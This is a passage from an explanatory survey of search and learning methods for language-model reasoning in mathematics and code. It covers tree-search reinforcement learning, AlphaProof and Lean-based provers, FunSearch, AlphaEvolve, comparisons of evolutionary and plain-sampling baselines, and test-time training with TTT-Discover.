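| Ordinary RLVR, 1,875 steps | 1,883 | 62.02 |
| DeepSearch, 50 steps | 330 | 62.95 |

With nearly equal compute, tree search scored 1.2 points higher than ordinary training, which still scored lower after almost six times as much training. The first version of DeepSearch scored 60.27, worse than no further training. Better rules for assigning credit raised this to 62.32, and comparing nodes across the whole tree produced the rest of the gain. Some of the advantage may also come from concentrating on hard problems, since Wu and colleagues didn't test their tree search without filtering for them.

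BroRL got the ProRL model past the same plateau with plain sampling, using larger groups of answers to reach 63.0 in 174 hours. DeepSearch took about 21 hours on 16 GPUs, so tree search may need less compute, but differences in hardware could affect this comparison.

Trees can also help with credit assignment. Suppose a model begins a solution, continues with either step A or step B, and finishes each version four times. Three of the answers with A are correct, but only one with B is. The average success rate is 50%, so A gets a credit of +0.25 and B gets −0.25. If each answer got a single score for all its steps, training would discourage A in the answer that failed. TreeRL (2025) and several related methods use the results of later branches to score earlier steps, which is closer to how AlphaGo Zero gives every move a separate target.

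*OPTS-TTPO* (Lu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) uses branching mainly to find rare successes. The model first writes complete answers. The method then uses a learned value function to search for a point after which an answer turned out worse than the model's answers normally do from there, and the model writes a new ending from that point.

Branching can distort training. If three endings share one beginning, simply adding up their contributions gives the endings three times their normal weight relative to the beginning. Lu and colleagues correct for this by giving each ending a third of its normal weight. In a test with 15 extra endings, the relative bias in the direction of training was about 0.12 with this correction and 0.49 without it.

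They compared their method with three kinds of reinforcement learning that don't use trees. They trained every method for 400 steps with 4,096 rollouts per step. The table shows results on 902 mathematics problems, and each comparison uses the best of the three tree-free methods.

| Starting model | Average accuracy: without tree | With tree | Pass@32: without tree | With tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
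| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 50.1% | 50.9% | 73.8% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.1% | 61.2% | 76.5% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 63.1% | 64.4% | 76.6% | 78.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.9% | 68.8% | 80.5% | 81.3% |

The gains reach about two percentage points, and average accuracy didn't improve for the strongest model. A new ending is shorter than a full answer, so the tree may have generated fewer tokens for the same number of rollouts. The value function requires extra computation that the number of rollouts doesn't include.

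That value function was also a weak point. In a separate test, up to 15 extra expansions raised the average reward by 0.119 when the search was given the correctness of each answer, but by only 0.025 when it used the learned value function. Part of this gap exists because a search with that information can pick a correct answer. Still, the result fits DeepSeek's experience that good value estimates for text are hard to learn.

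### Searching in games and teaching the results as text

Another approach is to run tree search in domains where it already works and train a language model on the results. In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) trained MuZero-like programs on four small board games. For each position, a search of 50 simulations chose a move. Software then turned the search record into text that compared this move with an alternative and described possible continuations, each checked against the rules.

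The language model practiced on these positions without seeing the search records, and training moved its token probabilities towards those of a fixed copy that did see them. As a control, Molfetta and colleagues used the same training procedure with moves from a simple rule-based player that didn't search.

| Model | Mathematics score before | After rule-based examples | After search examples |
|---|---|---|---|
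| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.1 | 33.9 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, long reasoning off | 48.3 | 51.0 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, long reasoning on | 74.9 | 74.9 | 75.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 19.3 | 19.2 |

The first model's mathematics score rose by 12.5 points even though it trained only on games. But the control accounts for 9.8 of those points, so most of the gain didn't require search. The base model may have learned to work through a problem and give its answer in the expected form. Search had only a small effect on the other models' mathematics scores. Its benefit was clearer in unfamiliar games, where the first model's win rate rose from 15% to 35% with rule-based examples and to 45% with search examples.

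### Is long reasoning already a search?

A model that writes "wait", rejects an approach and tries another seems to search without a separate program to manage a tree. DeepSeek describes its reinforcement learning as encouraging "in-context search". On this view, explicit trees are largely unnecessary because training on correct answers teaches the model when to branch, check its work and go back.

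Schultz and colleagues showed that a language model can learn to search by writing out a tree as text. Their board-game model wrote a small tree, up to three levels deep, before choosing a move, and it played better with a larger search budget. It learned to do this from complete example trees with engine evaluations. R1-Zero, by contrast, was rewarded only for its final answer and format, so its training didn't require its backtracking to work like a tree search.

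DeepSeek's evidence is a comparison of long reasoning with repeated short attempts. R1 solved 61.8% of competition problems from 2024, while GPT-4o, which wrote about 700 tokens per answer, solved 24.7%. Taking the most common of 16 GPT-4o answers used more tokens than R1 but barely improved the result. DeepSeek's explanation is that separate attempts can't build on one another. But R1 and GPT-4o differ in much more than backtracking, so this comparison can't show that R1's reasoning works as a search.

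*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea more directly. Language models played four-in-a-row on a 4 × 9 board, and another model, GPT-5, built trees from the moves considered in 9,696 reasoning traces from 14 of them. Models that considered more moves won more often. The 14 models' average search depth ranged from 1 to about 3.5 moves, whereas earlier research estimated 4 to 6 for people. After accounting for the number of first moves considered, greater depth didn't predict more wins.

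The researchers then tried to predict each model's choice from its tree using two formulas. The first carried values back from the deepest positions, as a game program would. The second used only the position immediately after each possible move, and it predicted every model's choices better. It alone was right 1,236 times, while the first alone was right 512 times. An experiment that removed selected paragraphs from the reasoning also indicated that the choice depended mainly on the shallow part of the tree.

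These models appear to search broadly but make little use of what they find further ahead. Chen and colleagues could analyze only models with complete reasoning traces, which excluded the leading proprietary ones. Newer models may also plan better. The result comes from one game, whereas in mathematics a model can abandon an approach when it finds a contradiction, without comparing an opponent's replies.

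Two kinds of experiment could help settle whether a model's written reasoning already works as a search. The first changes what the model finds in a branch. If the reasoning works as a search, evidence that a promising approach fails should make the model choose another, even when that evidence appears several steps ahead. The second compares a single long answer, many separate answers and an explicit tree, using the same strong reasoning model and the same total computation for each. If training has already taught the model to search well, the tree should add little.

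### Does the advantage survive at equal cost?

Tree search often looks better partly because it uses more computation. *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (2026) notes that MCTS takes more computing time than sampling several answers and choosing the best. *Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (2025) reports both the total number of tokens, including those in discarded branches, and the length of the path that led to the answer.

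Tree search can still find more correct answers than separate sampling with the same number of tokens. *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* (2026) reports a test of Llama-3.1-8B on AIME problems with a budget of 30,000 tokens. Separate sampling produced 48 correct answers out of 1,039, and MCTS produced 144 out of 916. But answers in a tree share their beginnings, so many of the correct ones may be variations on the same solution, and the number of problems solved may not have tripled.

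Lu and colleagues found that explicit tree search solved only one or two percentage points more problems than separate sampling when both used the same small Qwen3 model and the same number of rollouts. When the search could check answers against the known solutions, 128 rollouts found a correct answer to 82.6% of problems, compared with 80.8% for separate sampling. Without those solutions, the search relied on its learned value function and a majority vote, and it got 67.9% right, compared with 66.9% for separate sampling.

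## Where does the full loop work with a language model?

The loop transfers most completely to formal proof, in which a language model writes mathematics as code for a program to check. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used every part of AlphaGo Zero's method. It used tree search to find proofs, trained on what the search found, and practised on a huge supply of new problems. In 2024 it solved three of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for secondary-school students. In 2026, general-purpose language models solved all six of that year's problems in the same formal language, without a separate tree search.

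### What a proof assistant provides

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. All the systems described here use Lean, a proof assistant in which definitions, theorems and proofs are code. Lean displays the goals that still need a proof. The user changes these goals with commands called tactics, and the proof is complete when no goals are left.

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives a small example of a Lean proof. The theorem assumes that two whole numbers satisfy a = b, and the goal is to prove b = a. A tactic that replaces a with b turns the goal into b = b, which Lean proves automatically. A small program called the kernel then checks the finished proof. People can also export a proof and check it independently, according to Lean's chief architect, de Moura (*Lean*, 2026).

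Lean therefore has most of the properties that made Go suitable for the loop. Each tactic has an exact result, a program can return to any earlier set of goals, and the final verdict is certain. Lean also rejects a tactic that doesn't apply as soon as the prover tries it, whereas nothing comparable checks the steps of an argument in ordinary text.

Lean may accept a step that leaves the prover with an impossible goal. For example, to prove that x² ≥ 0 for every number x, a prover might apply the rule that the product of two non-negative numbers is non-negative. It must then prove that x ≥ 0, which is false for negative numbers. The prover therefore needs its own estimate of which goals are promising.

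Theorem proving still lacks two of Go's advantages. A Go player has at most 362 moves to choose from, but a tactic is text that can name any theorem in the library or introduce a new formula. There is also no opponent to keep the difficulty matched to the prover's skill.

### How AlphaProof learned

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) announced AlphaProof, and the full method appeared in *Nature* in November 2025. Chen and Jiang (2026) go through it in detail in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*.

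AlphaProof's network started as a language model trained on code and mathematical text. It then learned to predict the next tactic in Lean proofs written by people. AlphaGo Zero had no such initial training, but AlphaProof needed it because random tactics would almost never finish a proof. The training also let the network narrow an open-ended choice of tactics to a few sensible ones for the search to try.

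The network also estimates a value for each set of goals. Every tactic subtracts one point, so the value is roughly minus the number of steps still needed. A tree search like AlphaGo Zero's uses these suggestions and values, and runs each suggested tactic in Lean to get the next set of goals.

Proofs required one change to the search. A tactic can split a goal into several subgoals, and the prover has to prove all of them. AlphaProof scores the split by its longest branch, so if two subgoals need 3 and 8 more steps, the value is −8. It works first on the subgoal that looks hardest. That subgoal determines the tactic's value, much as an opponent's best reply determines the value of a move in Go.

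AlphaProof also needed far more problems than people had written in Lean. The team trained a Gemini model to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean, and it turned about one million problems into about 80 million formal statements.

Wrong translations could still be useful, because AlphaProof tried to disprove statements as well as prove them, and Lean can check disproofs too. Suppose a problem says that n < 2n for every positive whole number n, and the translation leaves out "positive". The new statement is false, because 0 is not less than 0, but AlphaProof could learn from disproving it. Attempting both also made success more likely, because either a statement or its negation is true, much as one side wins every game of Go. However, the search may not find a proof of either.

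AlphaProof had no opponent to keep the difficulty right, so a scheduling program gave priority to problems that AlphaProof had not solved or had solved only sometimes. It assigned more search to problems that AlphaProof repeatedly failed to solve. The network then trained on the successful proofs and disproofs. Chen and Jiang report that AlphaProof eventually needed fewer search steps for the same problems, which suggests that the network had learned some of what the search used to find.

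### Training during the contest

When the trained AlphaProof failed at every attempt on an olympiad problem, it generated variants of the problem, such as simpler, more general or analogous versions, and ran the same training loop on them and the original. The network could then learn from proofs of easier variants before it tried the original again. Changing a model's weights while it works on a problem is called *test-time training*.

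For the 2024 IMO, people translated the problems into Lean. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest in the contest, which only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Their combined score was 28 out of 42, a silver-medal score one point below gold.

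The systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. Chen and Jiang put the main training at tens of thousands of TPU-days (one TPU-day is one Google chip running for a day). Accounts of the extra training for each contest problem range from several TPU-days (Chen and Jiang's figure) to hundreds. The higher figure is more plausible, because several TPU-days spread over three days would mean a few chips at most.

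### Do newer provers keep the tree?

Some do, but many now leave the search to the model's own reasoning. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), whose own system keeps a tree, notes this change among open-source provers trained by reinforcement learning. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports strong results from both designs. (The Putnam is a North American contest for undergraduates.)

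| Prover | How it finds proofs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aristotle | Monte Carlo tree search combined with informal reasoning | Gold-medal level at the 2025 IMO |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | A model trained to call tools | 11 of 12 problems, 2025 Putnam |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | A general coding agent that can use Lean | 12 of 12 problems, 2025 Putnam |

These results come from different contests, so they don't show which design is better. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) compared designs more directly, using a system called AlphaProof Nexus. In the basic version, the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro writes a proof, reads Lean's error messages and revises it. The full version can also call AlphaProof, and it evolves a shared pool of unfinished proofs.

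The full version solved 9 of 353 open problems, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. The problems came from a catalogue of questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators posed. In one run on problem 125, the language model, Gemini, divided the proof into four goals, and AlphaProof's tree search proved three of them. Gemini then broke the fourth into smaller lemmas, which AlphaProof could prove.

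The basic version later solved the same nine problems, though it cost more on the hardest ones. Tsoukalas and colleagues made this comparison only on problems the full version had already solved, so it doesn't show how the basic version would do on the other 344.

*h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a simple loop can write proofs in Lean. A language model edits a Lean file and sees any errors after each edit. It can also search Lean's library and test fragments of a proof. If a submitted proof fails, the model summarises its progress and mistakes, then continues from the same file. The program, also called h1, leaves the model to decide how to divide the proof and which approach to try next.

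Using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, h1 solved all six 2026 IMO problems in one run each, at about $8 per problem. Moalla and colleagues also compared h1 with AlphaProof Nexus on five open Erdős problems, using Gemini 3.1 Pro for both.

| System | Success rate | Average cost when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Full AlphaProof Nexus | 76% | $317 |
| Basic AlphaProof Nexus, three attempts | 75.4% | $191 |
| h1, one long attempt | 82.5% | $121 |

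The comparison covers only problems that all three systems solved at least once, so it leaves out problem 125, which the full version of AlphaProof Nexus solved but h1 failed to solve in sixteen attempts. AlphaProof and evolution evidently still helped on that problem, but h1 did better for less money on the other five.

The way a model uses Lean also matters. Moalla and colleagues ran h1 and another simple loop, AxProverBase, with the same small Gemini model and the same $20 limit per problem. h1 solved 69 of 100 Putnam problems and AxProverBase solved 18. AxProverBase rewrites the whole proof after each round of errors, while h1 lets the model correct one part at a time. Frequent exact feedback may partly replace the value function used in a tree search, because the model can fix a wrong step before building on it.

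On 100 research-level problems with known solutions, DeepSeek V4 Flash in h1 solved 50, as many as AlphaProof, with a spending limit of less than $0.30 per problem. DeepSeek is the newer model and may have seen some of those solutions in training. Having seen the solutions can't explain the 2026 IMO results, because GPT-5.6 Sol came out before the contest.

h1 doesn't change the model's weights, so it searches without learning from the search. Its results show that a strong model can find difficult proofs without a separate tree, but not how the model became strong. Developers disclose little about how they train their leading models, and some of that training may use checked proofs. AlphaProof remains the clearest public example of a language model going through the full loop.

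### The October 2026 manuscripts

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a much larger set of results from an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. Most came from one fixed procedure, which on average used as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent.

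Many of the manuscripts came with proof code that Lean can check. According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI warned that some of the results without such code could contain problems.

OpenAI has disclosed very little about the training. In September, it said that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems in less than a month of training, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. It didn't say in that statement whether the training used Lean, tree search or problems that the model set itself.

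A Lean proof also doesn't show that Lean guided the discovery. An internal version of the Astra model found the arguments for the results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released in August 2026. People then used the model to write up the arguments, and the model translated them into Lean only after that.

### Proving the right statement

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its writer intended. h1 produced a valid disproof of a formal version of the Poincaré conjecture that had left out a condition. Mathematicians have accepted a proof of the real conjecture for about two decades. During AlphaProof's training, a mistake like this would only have created another practice problem, but it could mislead someone trying to settle an open conjecture.

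Most errors are harder to notice than a disproof of a famous theorem. AlphaProof Nexus had already proved versions of two Erdős problems when Tsoukalas and colleagues found that the word "density" was ambiguous and that these versions used only one of its meanings. They corrected the statements, and the system solved the corrected versions too. It also proved a version of a problem posed by the mathematician Ben Green for real-valued functions. Green explained that he had meant complex-valued functions, and the researchers had to write a new statement for the system to prove.

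Simple tests can catch some translation mistakes. Tsoukalas and colleagues used Gemini to translate 492 open questions about number sequences into Lean. Before attempting a conjecture, AlphaProof Nexus had to prove that the formal definition gave the correct first few terms. But a wrong definition can pass this test. For example, the powers of two and the largest numbers of regions formed by joining points on a circle both begin 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, but their next terms are 32 and 31 respectively. People therefore still reviewed the translations before the team reported 44 new proofs. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes newer systems that also check the meaning of formal statements, including Theo, which tests proposed definitions by proving simpler facts about them.

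Lean also provides no measure of whether a theorem is worth proving. It checks a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 the same way it checks a proof of a major conjecture. People posed the problems that were translated for AlphaProof's training set, as well as the olympiad and Erdős problems. One exception among AlphaProof Nexus's results is a 1996 graph-theory conjecture from Graffiti, a program that generates conjectures. Tsoukalas and colleagues suggest connecting such programs to provers, but choosing the conjectures that matter would still require people or some other test.

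## How does evolutionary search with language models find new solutions?

A Lean proof either passes or fails. Many other problems have a graded score, such as the size of a set or the running time of a program, so a search can build on partly good solutions. *Evolutionary search* does this by keeping a pool of candidate solutions, varying the better ones, scoring the results and repeating. Programmers tried it decades ago with random changes to code, most of which broke the program. A language model can instead propose changes that a programmer might make.

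Keeping partial progress can greatly reduce the number of attempts a search needs. Suppose a solution needs ten improvements, and each attempt has a 1% chance of finding the next one. The chance of finding all ten in one attempt is 1 in 10^20. A search that keeps each improvement and builds on it needs about 100 attempts per improvement, or 1,000 in total. This works only if each improvement raises the score by itself.

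### FunSearch and the cap set problem

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in December 2023, used this method to find new results on open mathematical problems. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues) describes its results on cap sets. A cap set is a set of points with no three on a line. Each point is a list of n digits, all 0, 1 or 2, and three points lie on a line if their digits in every position add up to a multiple of three. With two digits there are nine points, and the largest cap set has four. With eight digits there are 6,561 points, and nobody knows how large a cap set can be.

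The researchers wrote a fixed program that gives every point a priority, then goes through the points from highest to lowest, adding each one to a set unless it completes a line. FunSearch evolved only the function that sets the priorities. The first version gave every point the same priority, so the program went through the points in dictionary order and kept all those without a 2, which is 2^8 = 256 points for eight digits.

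FunSearch improves the function by repeating four steps:

1. *Choose parents.* It draws two functions from the pool, favouring those that are short and score well.
2. *Rewrite.* It shows them to a language model, with the worse one labelled version 0 and the better one version 1, and the model writes version 2.
3. *Score.* It runs the new function and counts the points in the resulting cap set. It discards functions that crash, take too long or give an invalid set.
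4. *Store.* It adds the new function and its score to the pool.

If the search always favoured the best function so far, the pool would soon fill with near copies of it. FunSearch therefore divides the pool into "islands" that evolve separately. From time to time it empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each one with a copy of a top function from a surviving island.

Using about a million samples from the language model, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points for eight digits, beating the previous record of 496. The result was a short program, so the researchers could read it and simplify it by hand into an explicit construction. On a related problem, they noticed that an evolved function treated the digits very symmetrically, which helped them construct larger sets than FunSearch had initially found.

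### AlphaEvolve

FunSearch evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, can evolve whole files of hundreds of lines and needs thousands of samples instead of millions. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) attribute part of this improvement to better language models, which had helped FunSearch little. AlphaEvolve also gives its models more information. The prompt contains several earlier programs with their scores and any notes from the user, and the model replies with edits to the current program. A fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, writes many of the proposals, while the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro supplies occasional better ones.

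AlphaEvolve combines islands with ideas from MAP-Elites, another method for keeping variety. MAP-Elites sorts programs into cells by features such as structure or running time and keeps the best program in each cell, so a program with an unusual approach can survive even if more conventional programs outscore it. *CODEEVOLVE* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source system that uses both islands and MAP-Elites, and explains how they work together.

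One of AlphaEvolve's best-known results continues AlphaTensor's work on matrix multiplication. For 4 × 4 matrices in ordinary arithmetic, Strassen's method, which uses 49 multiplications, was still the record among methods that also extend to larger matrices. AlphaTensor built its solutions one move at a time, whereas AlphaEvolve evolved a standard optimisation program that gradually adjusts numbers to reduce an error.

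The winning version took 15 successive changes. Some added random noise so that the program would explore more, and others penalised numbers that were far from whole or half numbers, because a valid algorithm has to be exact. The evolved program found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. This saves one multiplication in 49, and the saving compounds when a program splits a large matrix into blocks and applies the method at every level. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, there are five levels and the total saving is about 10%.

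Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%.

### Programs that search

In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. They mostly used what they call its "search mode", in which the evolved program searches for a mathematical object instead of describing one directly. The program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best object it can, and its score is the quality of that object.

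Search mode makes better use of the language model because a single call produces a procedure that may check millions of candidate objects by itself. A call costs vastly more than checking one object, so if each call produced only one object, an ordinary program that makes small random changes could try far more objects for the same money.

Each new procedure starts from the best object found so far. Early in a run, the procedures that score well tend to search broadly, while later ones make small adjustments to an already good object. The final object may come from a chain of procedures, none of which could have found it alone. This makes it hard to understand how the search succeeded, although mathematicians can still study the object.

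Georgiev and colleagues also tried a harder "generalizer mode", which scores a program on problems of many sizes and so rewards a pattern that works for all of them. For one problem, AlphaEvolve found such a pattern, Google's Deep Think proved it correct, and AlphaProof turned the proof into Lean code.

The cost of the search depends on the problem. On a fairly easy one, the cheapest way to beat the published record was to run a small language model many times, which cost a few dollars in total. But the small model couldn't find the most elaborate constructions on a harder problem. Adding some calls to a weaker model sometimes worked better than using only the strongest one, perhaps because the weaker model's proposals were more varied.

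Small teams can also find new results with open-source versions. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues, 2026) used one called OpenEvolve to fill grids with as many 1s as possible. No three rows and three columns may have a 1 at all nine of their crossings. Mathematicians had proved that 116 is an upper limit for a grid of 11 rows and 21 columns, but nobody had shown that a grid could reach it. OpenEvolve found one that does, so the maximum is exactly 116.

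It settled two other grid sizes in the same way, for $15 to $30 each. As a check, Bhan and colleagues ran it on seven sizes with known answers, and it reached the best possible number on only four. So when such a search falls short of a limit, a better solution may well exist.

### Search without learning

Of the three parts of AlphaGo Zero's method, AlphaEvolve has only search. Its language models' weights don't change during a run. All the progress is in the pool of programs, which affects the models only through the prompt. AlphaGo Zero's earlier games made its later searches better, but AlphaEvolve carries nothing over from one problem to the next unless a person adds it to the prompt.

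In one indirect exception, AlphaEvolve found a way to speed up the training of Gemini, the family of models it uses. Faster training can lead to better models, but it doesn't teach them what AlphaEvolve discovered about a particular problem.

Because the search keeps the model's weights fixed, users don't need access to the weights or the hardware to train them. They can also switch to a better model as soon as a developer releases one.

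### Does evolution do the work?

The successes don't show how much the evolutionary algorithm contributes, because a strong language model, a good scoring program and thousands of attempts might find the same solutions without it. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested this on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. They compared three methods, each with a budget of $20 per problem, and used Gemini 2.5 models throughout.

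- *ShinkaEvolve* is an open-source evolutionary system from the company Sakana AI. It has rules for choosing parents, rejects programs that are too similar to earlier ones, and learns which of several language models to call.
- *Plain sampling* asks the model for many separate programs and keeps the best.
- *Conditioned sampling* generates a batch of programs, then shows the model a random selection of those that ran successfully and asks for another batch. It doesn't favour programs with high scores.

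Plain sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two of the nine problems and tied it on two, while conditioned sampling beat it on four and tied it on two. The table shows five of the nine problems, with AlphaEvolve's results for reference.

| Problem | Better if | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Plain sampling | Conditioned sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
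| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Spheres touching a central sphere in 11 dimensions | higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Total radius of 26 circles packed in a square | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

ShinkaEvolve ran only once on each problem, so luck may have decided some of the comparisons. The budget was also small, and on the sphere problem all three methods fell far short of AlphaEvolve, which probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance. Still, if ShinkaEvolve's rules for choosing parents helped a lot, they should have given it a clear lead over a method that ignores scores when choosing which programs to show.

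How people stated the problem mattered more than which search method they used. AlphaEvolve had improved the bound in the uncertainty inequality from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three methods also reached 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then restated the problem to make it easier to optimise and to allow a wider class of functions. With the same $20 budget, every method reached 0.3482. The restatement improved the bound by about 20 times as much as AlphaEvolve's search had.

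Hints in the prompt also affect the results. ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt for packing circles includes advice such as where to place large and small circles. With this advice, ShinkaEvolve found the best known packing in all three runs, but with a bare description of the problem it did so in only one of three. A comparison in which one system gets better hints can therefore make that system's search look more efficient than it is.

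Estimates of how much human work AlphaEvolve requires vary. Georgiev and colleagues report that preparing a problem usually took up to a few hours. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of expert users, found that they spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The difference may be because Georgiev and colleagues worked on mathematical problems with well-defined scores.

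Assumpção and colleagues report results more favourable to evolutionary methods. Their system, CodeEvolve, beat both OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems with equal budgets. After experiments that removed individual components, they attributed its performance to the way the components work together. Design can evidently make one evolutionary system better than another, but these comparisons don't show how plain sampling would have done.

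### What changes during a run

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) looked at individual edits instead of final scores. Its dataset, EvoTrace, records 121 runs of four evolutionary systems on six mathematical problems and ten programming-contest problems. Each run had 100 rounds. A language model sorted the edits into nine types, and its labels agreed well with human labels on a sample.

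The most common edits tuned a constant, such as a step size or the number of repetitions. Edits that made the code more efficient, changed its overall structure or added an outside library were much rarer but more likely to raise the score.

Ordinary software can tune constants without a language model. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of runs and tuned them with Bayesian optimisation, a standard method for choosing settings, using only 24 evaluations per program. This improved 22 of the 36 programs. In 13 of the 15 cases where a comparison was possible, the tuned program was at least as good as its run's final result. On these mathematical problems, a tuning program using few evaluations could have done most of what the later rounds of evolution achieved.

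Much of the search also repeated itself. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines the model added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, usually about five rounds before. This share grew during 118 of the 121 runs. Restoring a line can make sense if deleting it was a mistake, but a model that isn't told what was rejected in earlier rounds may keep trying the same thing.

The best program was typically six edits away from the starting program on mathematical problems and four on programming problems, so most of the 100 rounds went into branches that didn't lead to it. Longer runs may behave differently, since AlphaEvolve's runs use thousands of samples and its matrix program needed 15 successive changes.

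The programming problems revealed a different weakness, which was overfitting. The systems optimised their score on public test cases, and Pelleriti and colleagues then scored the programs on the contest's private ones. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems they were tested on. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score rose during the run while its private result fell by 1,610 rating points. OpenEvolve gained 1,606 points on the private tests for the same problem. A mathematical construction doesn't have this weakness, because its score is what the mathematician wants to know. A program that has to work on new inputs needs to be tested on cases that weren't used in the search.

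### Putting learning back

If the model's weights can change during the search, it can learn from its attempts instead of only having some of them in its prompt. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) does this with TTT-Discover, a form of test-time training. It adds a small set of weights to gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and trains them on a single problem. In each of 50 training steps, the program picks eight earlier solutions, the model makes 64 attempts to improve each one, and the program uses the 512 scores to update the weights. A full run costs about $500.

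Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to raise the average reward, because people will use the trained model many times. Here the user needs just one excellent solution, and it doesn't matter how bad the other 25,599 attempts are. TTT-Discover therefore tries to raise

J = log(average of e^(βR))

where R is an attempt's reward and β sets how strongly the best attempts count. When β is close to zero, this is equivalent to raising the average. As β grows, it approaches raising the maximum.

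Suppose a model can attack a problem in a safe way that always scores 0.6, or in a risky way that scores 1 in a tenth of attempts and 0 in the rest. Dividing J by β puts it on the same scale as the rewards:

| Approach | Average reward | J/β when β = 1 | J/β when β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Risky | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.77 |

Training to maximize the average score would teach the model to choose the safe option. With β = 10, it learns to take the risk, which is right here because 64 risky attempts have a 99.9% chance of including at least one that scores 1. A very large β makes early training unstable, while a small one gives almost no signal later, when the remaining improvements are tiny. TTT-Discover therefore sets β separately for each starting solution to limit how far one update can move the policy.

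The program chooses starting solutions with a version of AlphaGo Zero's PUCT rule. It values a solution by the best score reached from it, not the average, and uses the solution's rank in the pool in place of the network's first guess.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared the results with 25,600 plain samples from the same model, which is the same number of attempts.

| Task | Better if | Best human | Best earlier AI | 25,600 plain samples | TTT-Discover |
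|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap problem | lower | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| GPU program TriMul, microseconds | lower | 1,371 | – | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| AtCoder fishing-net contest | higher | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | 567,062 |

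In 1955, Erdős posed the minimum overlap problem, which is to find how evenly one can spread the differences between two halves of a list of whole numbers. TTT-Discover improved on AlphaEvolve's bound by 16 times as much as AlphaEvolve had improved on the human record. Plain sampling from gpt-oss-120b also beat AlphaEvolve on this problem, perhaps because gpt-oss-120b is newer than the models AlphaEvolve used.

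The TriMul task was to make a calculation used in predicting protein shapes run faster on a graphics processor (GPU). TTT-Discover's winning program was about 15% faster than the best human entry on the chip used for training, and more than twice as fast on an older chip not used in training. On another GPU task, TTT-Discover didn't significantly beat the best human entry. In the AtCoder contest, it started from an earlier AI system's program that would already have come fifth.

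### Learning and reuse need each other

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also removed parts of TTT-Discover and ran it again on TriMul. Every version made the same number of attempts.

| Version | Best running time, microseconds |
|---|---|
| Full method | 1,203 |
| Simpler choice of starting solutions | 1,329 |
| Training on the average reward | 1,986 |
| No training, with earlier solutions reused | 2,061 |
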